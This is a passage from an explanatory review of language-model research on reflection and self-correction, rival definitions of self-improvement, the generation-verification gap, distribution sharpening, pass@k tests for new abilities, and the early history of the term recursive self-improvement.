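Later work raised doubts about whether reinforcement learning creates reflection. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites two attempts to reproduce the result. In one, the model already reflected before reinforcement learning began. In the other, the model learned to correct itself without using phrases like "aha moment", which suggests that counting such phrases could miss self-correction.

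### Situational or self-reflection, explicit or implicit

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, tests models that have had no reinforcement learning. It defines reflection as examining information, evaluating the reasoning behind it and adjusting later behaviour. The definition has two subdivisions. Reflection is situational if the information comes from another source, such as a different model, and it is self-reflection if the model wrote the information itself. It is explicit if the model writes that something is wrong, and implicit if the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the mistake. For the restaurant bill, the combinations look like this:

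| Who wrote the $96 solution? | Explicit reflection | Implicit reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Another model (situational) | "Wait, that solution leaves out the appetizer" | The model answers $108 without comment |
| The same model (self-reflection) | "Wait, I left out the appetizer" | The model answers $108 without comment |

A model can reflect explicitly and still give a wrong answer, for instance if it notices the missing appetizer but adds it incorrectly. The researchers infer implicit reflection only from a correct answer, which makes the category very broad. It includes a model that ignores the faulty solution and works out the bill from scratch, and one that simply remembers the answer to a trivia question.

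The researchers tested 40 partly trained versions of the OLMo-2 models on six sets of tasks. To test situational reflection, they gave each model a line of reasoning that contained a planted error. To test self-reflection, they used the model's own failed solutions. In both cases they added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. The model recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of model version and task set, and from at least one of its own errors in 154.

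A single success is weak evidence of reflection, since some of the sets with planted errors contained thousands of questions. The tests on the models' own errors were harder than usual, because they included only questions that every tested version of that size had got wrong. Models with more pre-training recovered from more planted errors and more often wrote that something was wrong. On one programming task, they learned to point out their own errors before they learned to fix them. These trends are more informative than a single success, and they are good evidence that some reflection exists before reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning may make it more frequent or useful.

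To detect explicit reflection, the researchers used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to classify whether each response acknowledged and addressed an error. They compared its labels with human labels on three of the task sets. Between 95% and 100% of the cases it flagged were real, but it found only 61% to 76% of the real cases, so the reported rates are probably too low. Counting the word "wait" would not have worked, because the researchers had supplied it themselves.

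### Reflection is not introspection

In all these uses, reflection concerns text or recorded actions. Introspection would require access to the model's own internal states, such as its uncertainty while computing the next token. A model can write "I left out the appetizer" after reading its solution, just as a person or another model could. "I was unsure about the tip" would be introspective only if the model's internal uncertainty caused it to write that. The wording alone can't show this, because the model may have learned from human writing that people say such things about tips.

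In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) identified reflective steps by phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check", and compared a model's internal activity at the start of those steps with its activity at the start of other steps. The average difference gave them a pattern they could measure in new responses. In a 14-billion-parameter model, this pattern predicted whether the final answer was right with a score of 0.85, where guessing would score 0.5. In QwQ-32B, the score was only 0.56.

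They also measured uncertainty more directly, by how widely one model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. This spread averaged 0.73 in steps just before a reflective step and 0.60 in steps before any other, so uncertainty seems to make reflection somewhat more likely. But the researchers measured this uncertainty from outside the model. A model could write "wait" more often when it is uncertain and still be unable to report its uncertainty accurately.

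### Counting words or comparing answers

Reflection looks important when researchers use keywords to measure how often a model appears to review its work, but the review may not change the answer. Yan and colleagues found that reflective steps made up 23.2% of one model's reasoning tokens on GSM8K and 35.9% on the harder MATH-500. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) likewise treats phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that a model is reconsidering.

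Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, instead defined a reflection as the text between two successive candidate answers in a chain of thought. If a model calculates a total of $108, checks the tip and gets $108 again, the check is one reflection. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to find the candidate answers. Human reviewers checked 100 of the responses and judged that 94% of the extracted answers were correctly identified.

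More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure can make reflection seem less effective than it is, because many reflections start from an answer that is already right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at first and checks every answer five times. If three of those checks fix a mistake, they make up only 0.6% of the 500 reflections but fix 15% of the wrong answers. Kang and colleagues' definition also leaves out corrections made before the first candidate answer. A model that starts to take 20% of $80, notices the missing appetizer and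 then gives $108 as its first total has not reflected under this definition. Their results therefore don't measure how often models correct intermediate steps.

Even reflections that change nothing can be useful as training data. Kang and colleagues took correct responses written by reasoning models and built training sets by cutting them off at different candidate answers, from the first to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these sets. Each set had 28 million tokens, so those with more reflections per response covered fewer problems. The set cut at the sixth answer covered 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the set cut at the first.

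Training on longer responses still gave better results. With one source of responses, average accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on responses cut at the sixth answer than on those cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the repeated checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. If so, training on reflection mainly teaches a model to solve problems on the first attempt.

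Another way to test whether reflection matters is to suppress it. Hard questions lead to both more reflection and lower accuracy, so the correlation between the two does not show that reflection causes errors. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by weakening the internal pattern they had found and giving the model the same questions again. On GSM8K, QwQ-32B used 32.4% fewer tokens and lost only 0.14 percentage points of accuracy. The smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 3.84 points on MATH-500 for a similar reduction in tokens, so reflection was not redundant for every model.

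In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to be less certain about the first word of a reflection when the reflection merely affirmed earlier work. They then prevented models from writing "wait" whenever its probability was low. This shortened the responses of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, while accuracy stayed nearly the same.

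Reflections also differ in what they contain. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish four types: checking earlier steps for errors, considering what would have happened under different conditions, identifying the cause of a failure, and changing the overall strategy. They found that models' reflections after an answer were mostly of the first type and rarely led to substantial changes. When prompted to reflect more fully, the models corrected 43 of 62 answers they had previously failed to fix. Because all 62 were wrong to begin with, this does not show how many right answers the same prompt would cause models to change to wrong ones. The four categories come from research on human thinking, but the paper uses them only to describe the text models produce and makes no claim about what happens inside the models.

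### Errors planted in a chain of thought

Researchers can also plant an error and see what the model does next. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On the restaurant bill, they might change the cost of the food from $90 to $70. The model could then do one of three things:

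- **Silent bypass:** it calculates a tip of $18 on $90 and answers $108, without mentioning the $70.
- **Self-correction:** it writes that the food costs $90, not $70, and answers $108.
- **Error propagation:** it calculates a tip of $14 on $70 and answers $84.

Silent bypass meets Essential AI's definition of implicit reflection, so the same response could count as reflection in one paper and as ignoring the written reasoning in another.

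Jia and Mu first classified the responses with a keyword rule, which treated "wait" and "actually" as signs of self-correction. The rule made systematic mistakes. Some of the planted text contained those words itself, and on GSM8K the model often took a shortcut to the right answer without any telltale phrase. When a language model replaced the rule as judge, the share of silent bypasses on GSM8K rose from 41% to 94.5%. The judge gave these results for Gemma-2-9B-IT:

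| Benchmark | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The first two columns depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu tried four versions of the instructions on the same 15,336 continuations, none of which had propagated the error, and the share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The number of propagated errors could not change because they did not resubmit those cases to the judge.

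A check of 500 continuations by two human annotators is better evidence that error propagation is easier to identify. The annotators always agreed on whether the error had propagated. Their agreed labels matched the study's in 96.2% of cases on that question, but in only 76.0% when all three categories counted. In most of the mismatches, the judge chose self-correction and both annotators chose silent bypass. The instructions that produced the 89.2% figure gave the labels closest to the annotators'. The table therefore probably overstates how often the model explicitly corrected itself.

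The results for error propagation also have a weakness. On BIG-Bench Hard, the software had marked some right answers as wrong, so the annotators reclassified 40% of a small sample of supposedly propagated errors as silent bypasses. But the overall pattern does not depend on that benchmark. Within MMLU, where every question has four options, the propagation rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% on a set of global facts. Gemma generally followed the planted error more often, and recovered less often, on subjects it found difficult, where a recheck would be most valuable.

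DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, propagated errors at lower rates than Gemma, with 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu think its training may have made it more likely to check its work. They also filtered its responses more strictly, so the two models' rates are not directly comparable.

### The same error from the model or the user

A planted error is not really the model's own, even if it appears in the model's chain of thought. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used planted errors to test whether a model treats an error differently depending on where it appears. The wrong statement was either in the user's message or in the model's response, which the model then continued. A model explained that the answer was 2 when the user's message stated that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same statement appeared in its own response, it ended the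 response without correcting it.

Tsui calls the difference a "self-correction blind spot" and measures it as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 models without specialised reasoning training. This figure is the relative drop in the correction rate when an error appears in the model's own response instead of a user's message, not the share of errors missed. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28.4% of the same errors in its own response has a blind spot of 64.5%. Models often fail to correct errors in their own responses that they can correct in a user's message, so missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation.

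The cause could be the label that marks the text as the model's, or the position of the error. An error in the user's message comes before the model's response begins, whereas an error in the model's own response comes partway through it. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, so Tsui makes claims about the speaker's role in the conversation and not about whether a model recognises its own writing.

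Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. This need not conflict with the finding that reasoning models can do without many of their "waits", because those models often write "wait" after an answer that is already right. Every response in Tsui's test contained an error, so the test could not measure how often adding "Wait" would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

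Training data may explain part of the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in datasets used for fine-tuning. In ordinary datasets, the typical example contained none. In two large datasets of responses written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

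The effect was much smaller for mistakes that models had made naturally. Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own responses and presented them in a user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to see the mistake, or because they had the knowledge but failed to use it. Planted errors let researchers compare the same mistake in a model's own response and in a user's message, but they are probably easier to catch than the mistakes a model makes by itself.

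## Self-improvement: rival definitions and a way to measure it

Researchers have called voting, self-training, revision and reflection "self-improvement". Surveys define the term in incompatible ways, so a method can be a standard example in one survey and out of scope in another.

### Four surveys, four definitions

Deng and colleagues require a change in the model's weights. Among methods that meet this requirement, they distinguish degrees of independence from people and from other models. Their scale is for models that handle both images and text:

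| Level | Name | Source of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No self-improvement | People collect and curate everything |
| L1 | Human-guided improvement | The model writes responses and people choose the better ones |
| L2 | Peer improvement | Other models supply the data |
| L3 | Hybrid self-improvement | The model collects its own data but uses outside verifiers or other outside help |
| L4 | Conditional self-improvement | The model runs its own data loop, but the images come from existing datasets |
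| L5 | High self-improvement | The model generates and curates both images and text |

A text-only model that trains on its own answers to existing questions would be roughly at L4, with the questions in place of the images. L2 is hard to reconcile with the formula *m*<sub>1</sub> = *I*(*m*<sub>0</sub>, *D*), because the model is supposed to help collect and organise the dataset *D*, and at L2 other models supply it. Deng and colleagues reply that an external model can count as a tool that the trained model uses, and they place such methods at the less independent end of the scale. This is a generous reading of their L2 example, LLaVA, because its developers decided to use GPT-4 to help build the training data, without any involvement from LLaVA.

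Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a process that repeats without continuing human annotation. They describe a cycle in which the model acquires data, selects from it, trains on the selection and refines its answers during inference, with automatic evaluation throughout. Self-improvement therefore includes prompted revision, though they exclude one-off refinement.

Chen and colleagues use a less demanding definition, under which a system improves itself if it helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, as judged by an evaluator. The process does not have to repeat, and the system's weights can stay fixed.

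*A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement* (Dong, Teleki and Caverlee, 2024) covers only methods that leave the weights fixed and use extra computation during inference. It groups them into independent methods, which change how the model selects or samples tokens; context-aware methods, which add material to the input, such as retrieved documents; and model-aided methods, which use other models.

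The table applies the four definitions to the same processes. Some entries are judgements, because the surveys do not discuss every case.

| Process | Deng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model revises its answer when prompted | No, only the answer changes | One stage of the cycle, not enough alone | Yes, if the new answer is better | Yes |
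| A model trains on its own majority answers | Yes, about L4 | Yes, if the rounds repeat | Yes, if the result is better | No, the weights change |
| A model trains on its own answers that match a key | Yes, about L3 | Yes, if the rounds repeat | Yes, if the result is better | No, the weights change |
| A model trains on a stronger model's answers | L2, although the formula suggests no | Yes, if the process is automatic and each round builds on the last | Only if the model takes part, for example by revealing where it fails | No, the weights change |

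No process could satisfy all four definitions, because Deng and colleagues require the weights to change and Dong and colleagues require them to stay fixed. This is partly a difference in scope, since Dong and colleagues call their subject "inference-time" self-improvement and don't deny that training can be self-improvement too.

Definitions disagree more fundamentally about the role of stronger models. Dong and colleagues allow a self-improving model to consult a stronger one during inference, while Yang and colleagues allow a stronger teacher to supply the training signal in every round. If a model only copies a teacher, calling the result *self*-improvement means little more than that no person wrote the data.

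Some recent methods combine training and inference. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) describes a test-time training method that looks for inputs the model is uncertain about, generates similar examples and fine-tunes the model on them. The weights change, as Deng and colleagues require, but only for the input at hand, so the method doesn't produce a lasting new model. Although the change happens during inference, the method falls outside Dong and colleagues' survey, which covers only methods that keep the weights fixed.

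*Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) has a model answer a question and then answer it again with its latest solution in view:

*a*<sub>*k*+1</sub> ~ *M*(· | *q*, *a*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Here *q* is the question, *a*<sub>*k*</sub> is the model's *k*th solution, and ~ means that the model *M* samples the next one. The later solutions, which tend to be better, then become training targets for the earlier ones. In Deng and colleagues' terms, the method starts as self-refinement and becomes self-improvement when training begins. *Beyond Self-Consistency* calls both parts "recursive self-improvement".

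The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) defines self-improvement as an update to an agent's model or scaffold that the agent itself brings about. This would include an agent's edits to its own scaffold, but not a revised answer that leaves the agent unchanged.

### The generation-verification gap

These definitions classify methods but do not measure how much a model gains from its own judgement. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed such a measure in *Mind the Gap*. In the process they studied, a model writes several answers to each question and checks them itself, and developers then train it on the answers that pass. The researchers would not call this self-improvement if an answer key did the checking.

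Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and its own check accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A second check accepts 90% of both. Out of 100 answers:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After the check that accepts 90% and 30% | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| After the check that accepts 90% of both | 45 | 45 | 50% |

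Selecting answers with the first check raises accuracy by 25 percentage points. The second check accepts right answers just as often, but selecting with it doesn't raise accuracy because it also accepts 90% of the wrong ones.

The generation-verification gap is this gain in accuracy, so it is 25 points for the first check and zero for the second. The general definition has two steps:

*M*<sub>*w*</sub>(*y* | *x*) ∝ *M*(*y* | *x*) × *w*(*s*(*x*, *y*))

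gap(*M*, *V*) = *J*(*M*<sub>*w*</sub>) − *J*(*M*)

*M*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model *M* gives answer *y* to question *x*. A verifier *V* gives the answer a score *s*(*x*, *y*), and *w* turns the score into a weight. In the example, the weight is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. The symbol ∝ means the new probabilities for each question are rescaled to add up to 1. *J* is the average accuracy. Researchers therefore need the correct answers to measure the gap, but the model does not see them. In self-improvement, *M* and *V* are the same model.

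The gap can be positive only if the model's answers to a question vary. If the model always got the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, 75% of the accepted answers would still be right, because the check removes more of the wrong ones. But the model would have no better answer to any question, so the gap would be zero.

Training adds another possible source of error. If the trained model's accuracy is within *ε* of the accuracy of the accepted answers, then:

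*J*(*M*<sub>1</sub>) − *J*(*M*<sub>0</sub>) ≥ gap − *ε*

With a gap of 25 points and an *ε* of 5, the trained model would be right at least 70% of the time.

The same check raises a better model's accuracy by fewer points. If the model started at 90%, selection would raise its accuracy to 96.4%, a gap of 6.4 points. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. It is 0.50 for the model that starts at 50% and 0.64 for the one that starts at 90%. These figures assume that the check is equally accurate for both models, which is usually not the case. When the researchers kept the verifier fixed and used stronger models to write the answers, the gap shrank because the remaining mistakes were harder to detect.

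### Where models gain from their own checks

Song and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pre-trained. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked each answer once. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly every type of check, even though they solved some of the problems. When models reasoned before scoring each answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute, but the absolute gap did not.

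A model may not improve by checking its own answers, even when the check is easy. In a 4-by-4 sudoku, no number may repeat in a row, column or block, so a finished grid is simple to check. Accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8% when the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, used its own checks, but the smaller models gained essentially nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that even this check needs some reasoning, and that the smaller models had probably seen more examples of checking mathematics than of checking sudoku. They acknowledge that they formed this explanation after seeing the results.

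On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, all the reported gaps were below one percentage point. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.5% correctly and gained 0.3 points from selection. A model that has not learned a fact is usually no better at checking an answer than at giving one.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a gap between models' ability to judge factual answers and their ability to supply them. They trained eight models on paraphrases of invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could supply it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to judge answers also declined less than their ability to supply them.

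Two papers define the "generation-verification gap" differently. Davidson and colleagues mainly compare a model's accuracy at generating answers with its accuracy at judging answers that a user proposes, though they also define a version for self-improvement in which the model proposes the answers. Song and colleagues measure the gain from selecting among the model's own answers. A model that can recognise the correct answer but never generates it has a large gap by Davidson and colleagues' main measure and none by Song and colleagues' measure, because none of its samples is worth selecting.

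They distinguish factual gaps from computational ones, as in sudoku, and from aesthetic ones, where a model prefers writing it could not match. Factual gaps can also produce contradictory judgements. After being trained on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Such a model would be an unreliable judge of its own older answers.

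When Song and colleagues repeated the process with four Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. In the first round, the two smaller models' accuracy rose by more than the gap. The extra gain came from putting answers in the required format, but a reader who only compared accuracy before and after training would have attributed it to the model's judgement.

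### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* how a model can gain anything without outside feedback. The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that self-training cannot create information the model did not already have. They answer that a model may contain a good response that is hard to produce, and that training can make it easier to produce. This saves computation without adding information.

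They call this process sharpening and define it as follows:

*M*′(*x*) ≈ arg max<sub>*y*</sub> *r*<sub>self</sub>(*y* | *x*; *M*)

Here *M* is the original model and *M*′ the sharpened one. The self-reward, *r*<sub>self</sub>, scores a response using only the original model, for example through its confidence or its judgement of the response. The sharpened model gives the response with the highest score, or one close to it. The theorems use a simple self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives the whole response:

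*r*<sub>self</sub>(*y* | *x*; *M*) = log *M*(*y* | *x*)

A model doesn't always produce its most probable response, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins a solution to the restaurant bill with "The" 60% of the time and "First" 40% of the time. After "The", it continues in one of two equally likely ways, so each of those solutions has a probability of 30%. After "First", it always continues the same way, so that solution has a probability of 40%. Software that always picks the most probable next token starts with "The" and misses the most probable solution.

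Finding a model's most probable response is computationally intractable in the worst case, although calculating the probability of a given response is easy. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that picking the most probable token at each step finds the most probable response if that response has a probability above one half. It is therefore enough for sharpening to raise the probability above one half, without making the model certain.

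Their measure of success allows for two kinds of shortfall. A model is (*ε*, *δ*)-sharpened if:

Pr<sub>*x*</sub>[*M*′(*y*\*(*x*) | *x*) ≥ 1 − *δ*] ≥ 1 − *ε*

Here *y*\*(*x*) is the original model's most probable response to prompt *x*. With *ε* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.1, the sharpened model gives that response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

One way to sharpen a model is to sample many responses to each prompt, keep the most probable and fine-tune the model on those. The cost depends on how often the best response turns up, which they measure with a coverage coefficient:

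*C* = average over *x* of 1 / *M*(*y*\*(*x*) | *x*)

If the most probable response to every prompt has a probability of 1%, *C* is 100. Up to constant factors, they prove that in the worst case any method that learns only from samples and their probabilities needs at least this many samples:

*C* log|Π| / (*ε*² (1 + log(*C*/*ε*)))

Π is the set of models that training could produce, and |Π| is its size. When *δ* is fixed, the fine-tuning method comes close to this limit, assuming that some model in Π can reproduce the distribution of the selected responses.

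They also analyse a reinforcement learning method, which needs further assumptions. The best response must be more probable than every other by some fixed factor, and the models in Π must not assign probabilities too far from the original model's. Deliberate exploration can remove the need for good coverage, but only if Π has a suitable structure and the original model's log-probabilities are bounded.

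None of these assumptions guarantees that the most probable response is correct. Huang, Block and colleagues treat the link between self-reward and performance as a separate, empirical question. In tests with seven models and six tasks, they sampled 50 responses per prompt and kept the most probable one. This was often more accurate than choosing the most probable next token at each step.

Sharpening towards a whole response can even undo the benefit of voting. Suppose a model reaches $108 by three different solutions, each with a probability of 20%, and $96 by one solution with a probability of 40%. A large vote returns the correct $108, because its solutions add up to 60%. But the most probable single solution gives $96. The ideal result of the reinforcement learning method is:

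*M*′(*y* | *x*) ∝ *M*(*y* | *x*)<sup>1 + 1/*β*</sup>

The setting *β* controls how close the new model must stay to the old one. With *β* = 1, the formula squares each probability before rescaling. The share of correct answers then falls from 60% to 43%, so the generation-verification gap is −17 points.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested the effect of training on this self-reward for longer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct initially solved 58.3% of the problems in MATH-500. Sharpening with early stopping raised this to 63.5%, but the score fell to 19.6% by the end of training. The training favoured responses that were too short, as He and colleagues found with a similar reward. When Mittal and colleagues removed the advantage of short responses, the final score was 60.0%. Training on correct answers instead of the self-reward gave 66.9%.

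In a similar run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the self-reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the collapse was not a failure to optimise. Moderate sharpening can help because probability and correctness are often correlated, but the single most probable response may be a poor one.

### Does self-improvement only bring out existing ability?

If self-improvement is sharpening, it may only bring out abilities that a model already has. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* takes this view, describing the aim as amplifying "hidden latent knowledge". The argument relies on three premises:

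- All the information that guides the training comes from the model.
- Training of this kind only makes some of the model's possible outputs more likely and others less likely.
- A model that can produce a correct solution, however rarely, already has the ability to solve the problem.

The premise about information does not hold when an answer key, a compiler or a proof checker scores the answers. He et al. argue that such scores can keep improving a model beyond the limits of its own confidence, because a compiler doesn't become less reliable as the model gets better. They make the same argument for rewards from unlabelled text, such as a reward for predicting the next token, because more text supplies more information.

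Even a perfect evaluator has difficulty with problems that the model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why, using the formula by which GRPO compares attempts at the same problem:

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r̄*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

Here *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the reward for attempt *i*, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are *r̄* and *σ*, and *ε* is now a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempt *i* more likely if *A*<sub>*i*</sub> is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt fails, all the rewards and their average are 0, so every *A*<sub>*i*</sub> is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

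The model may still learn to solve such a problem by training on others. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves individual steps, which the model can then combine into solutions it did not produce before. Suppose a problem takes 30 independent steps and the model gets each right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about 4% of the time.

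In Huang, Block and colleagues' proofs about sharpening, exploration finds the target with fewer samples, but the target is still the original model's most probable response. Exploration is therefore a weaker objection in the sharpening theory than it is when the reward comes from outside the model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making rare behaviour more common from finding behaviour that ordinary sampling would not reach. It attributes the latter to rewards combined with search, interaction or new information, not to reinforcement learning alone.

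The premise about rare solutions needs a limit on the number of attempts. Without one, it implies that a language model can already write any proof or program short enough for it to produce, because a model typically gives every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, but a beginner who knows the rules can't play like a champion. The data-processing inequality limits the information in a model, but it doesn't limit what the model can work out in a reasonable time.

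### Testing for new abilities with many attempts

Researchers usually set the limit with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the easier one on 50% of attempts and the harder one on 2%. After training, it solves the easier one on 95% and never solves the harder one.

| | Before training | After training |
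|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 26% | 47.5% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning were much better than the original models on a single attempt but solved fewer different problems. The trained models led when given only a few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, increased the range of problems a model could solve.

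Lucky guesses can inflate pass@*k*. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. They found that the original model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K and, excluding one ambiguous case, to five of six from AIME 2024. Guessing evidently does not explain most of the original model's successes on these problems.

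*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossover in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, pass@1 was 2.1 points higher, but the original model solved more problems when given 64 attempts at each. The guide calls this result "decisive", which is too strong for a small test of one training run. Song and colleagues saw the same trade-off when models selected their own training data. Over several rounds, accuracy rose when the models had few attempts per problem and fell when they had many.

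Other experiments found gains that persisted when models were given more attempts. In *KARL* (2026), a search agent scored higher with two attempts after reinforcement learning than the original model did with sixteen. Its developers conclude that the agent gained new abilities. But sixteen attempts may be too few to tell, because the original models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts would usually fail sixteen times in a row.

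*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers more direct evidence. After 1,000 training steps with a new objective, Qwen3-4B-Base solved every AIME 2025 problem that the original model solved, plus three that neither the original nor a GRPO-trained version solved. The original model also gave the new solutions low probabilities. Three problems is a small sample, and the researchers leave further study to later work. Mittal and colleagues also found higher pass@*k* after training a 4-billion-parameter model on correct answers.

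Reinforcement learning with an outside evaluator therefore doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve, although it often does. Differences in the training objective may explain some of the conflict. If training gives rare correct solutions too little weight, they can disappear from the model's samples even though the evaluator would accept them.

Cai and colleagues tried to extend that range deliberately. They gave five models 256 attempts at each training problem, and repeated this with different random samples to estimate how difficult each problem was for that model. They chose 20 problems, ten that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it had not solved. A teacher model supplied worked solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these before continuing with reinforcement learning. They repeated the procedure for three rounds, retesting what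 the model could solve at the start of each.

On three sets of mathematics problems, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. A few worked solutions seem to have made some unsolved problems accessible to reinforcement learning, but choosing harder problems may also have helped.

The teacher's solutions supplied outside information, so the experiment is consistent with the claim that a model can't add information to itself. It counts as evidence about self-improvement under Yang and colleagues' definition, which allows teachers in an automated cycle, but not under Song and colleagues' definition, which requires the model to judge its own answers.

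## Recursive self-improvement: from repeated training to AI research

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an improved AI system helps produce the next improvement. Suppose a program adjusts a chess-playing model ten times. The tenth version plays better chess, but the process is repeated, not recursive, because no version helped adjust the model. If each version wrote a better adjusting program for the next one, the process would be recursive. Authors disagree about how much the AI must contribute and how fast the improvement must be, so some say recursive self-improvement has been under way for some time and others say it has not begun.

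### From Good's machines to current use

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The economist Cunningham (2026) begins a collection of quotations in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* with Good's argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and may have coined it, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a 2007 book chapter, Yudkowsky defined a "seed AI" as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He expected true recursive self-improvement only after such a system had gained considerable general intelligence.

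Good's conclusion needs a further premise, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers made this premise explicit in 2010 and called it the "proportionality thesis". Cunningham and colleagues object that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if another input to research runs short.

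By 2026, people were also using "recursive self-improvement" for several other things. In January, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applied it to models that keep learning after their developers finish training them. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defined it much more strictly, as requiring an AI that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, their essay made the phrase popular on social media. OpenAI then wrote that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems. The software developer Willison (2026) explains the term as "when AI systems help train their successors", which does not require autonomy.

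### The case for a narrower meaning

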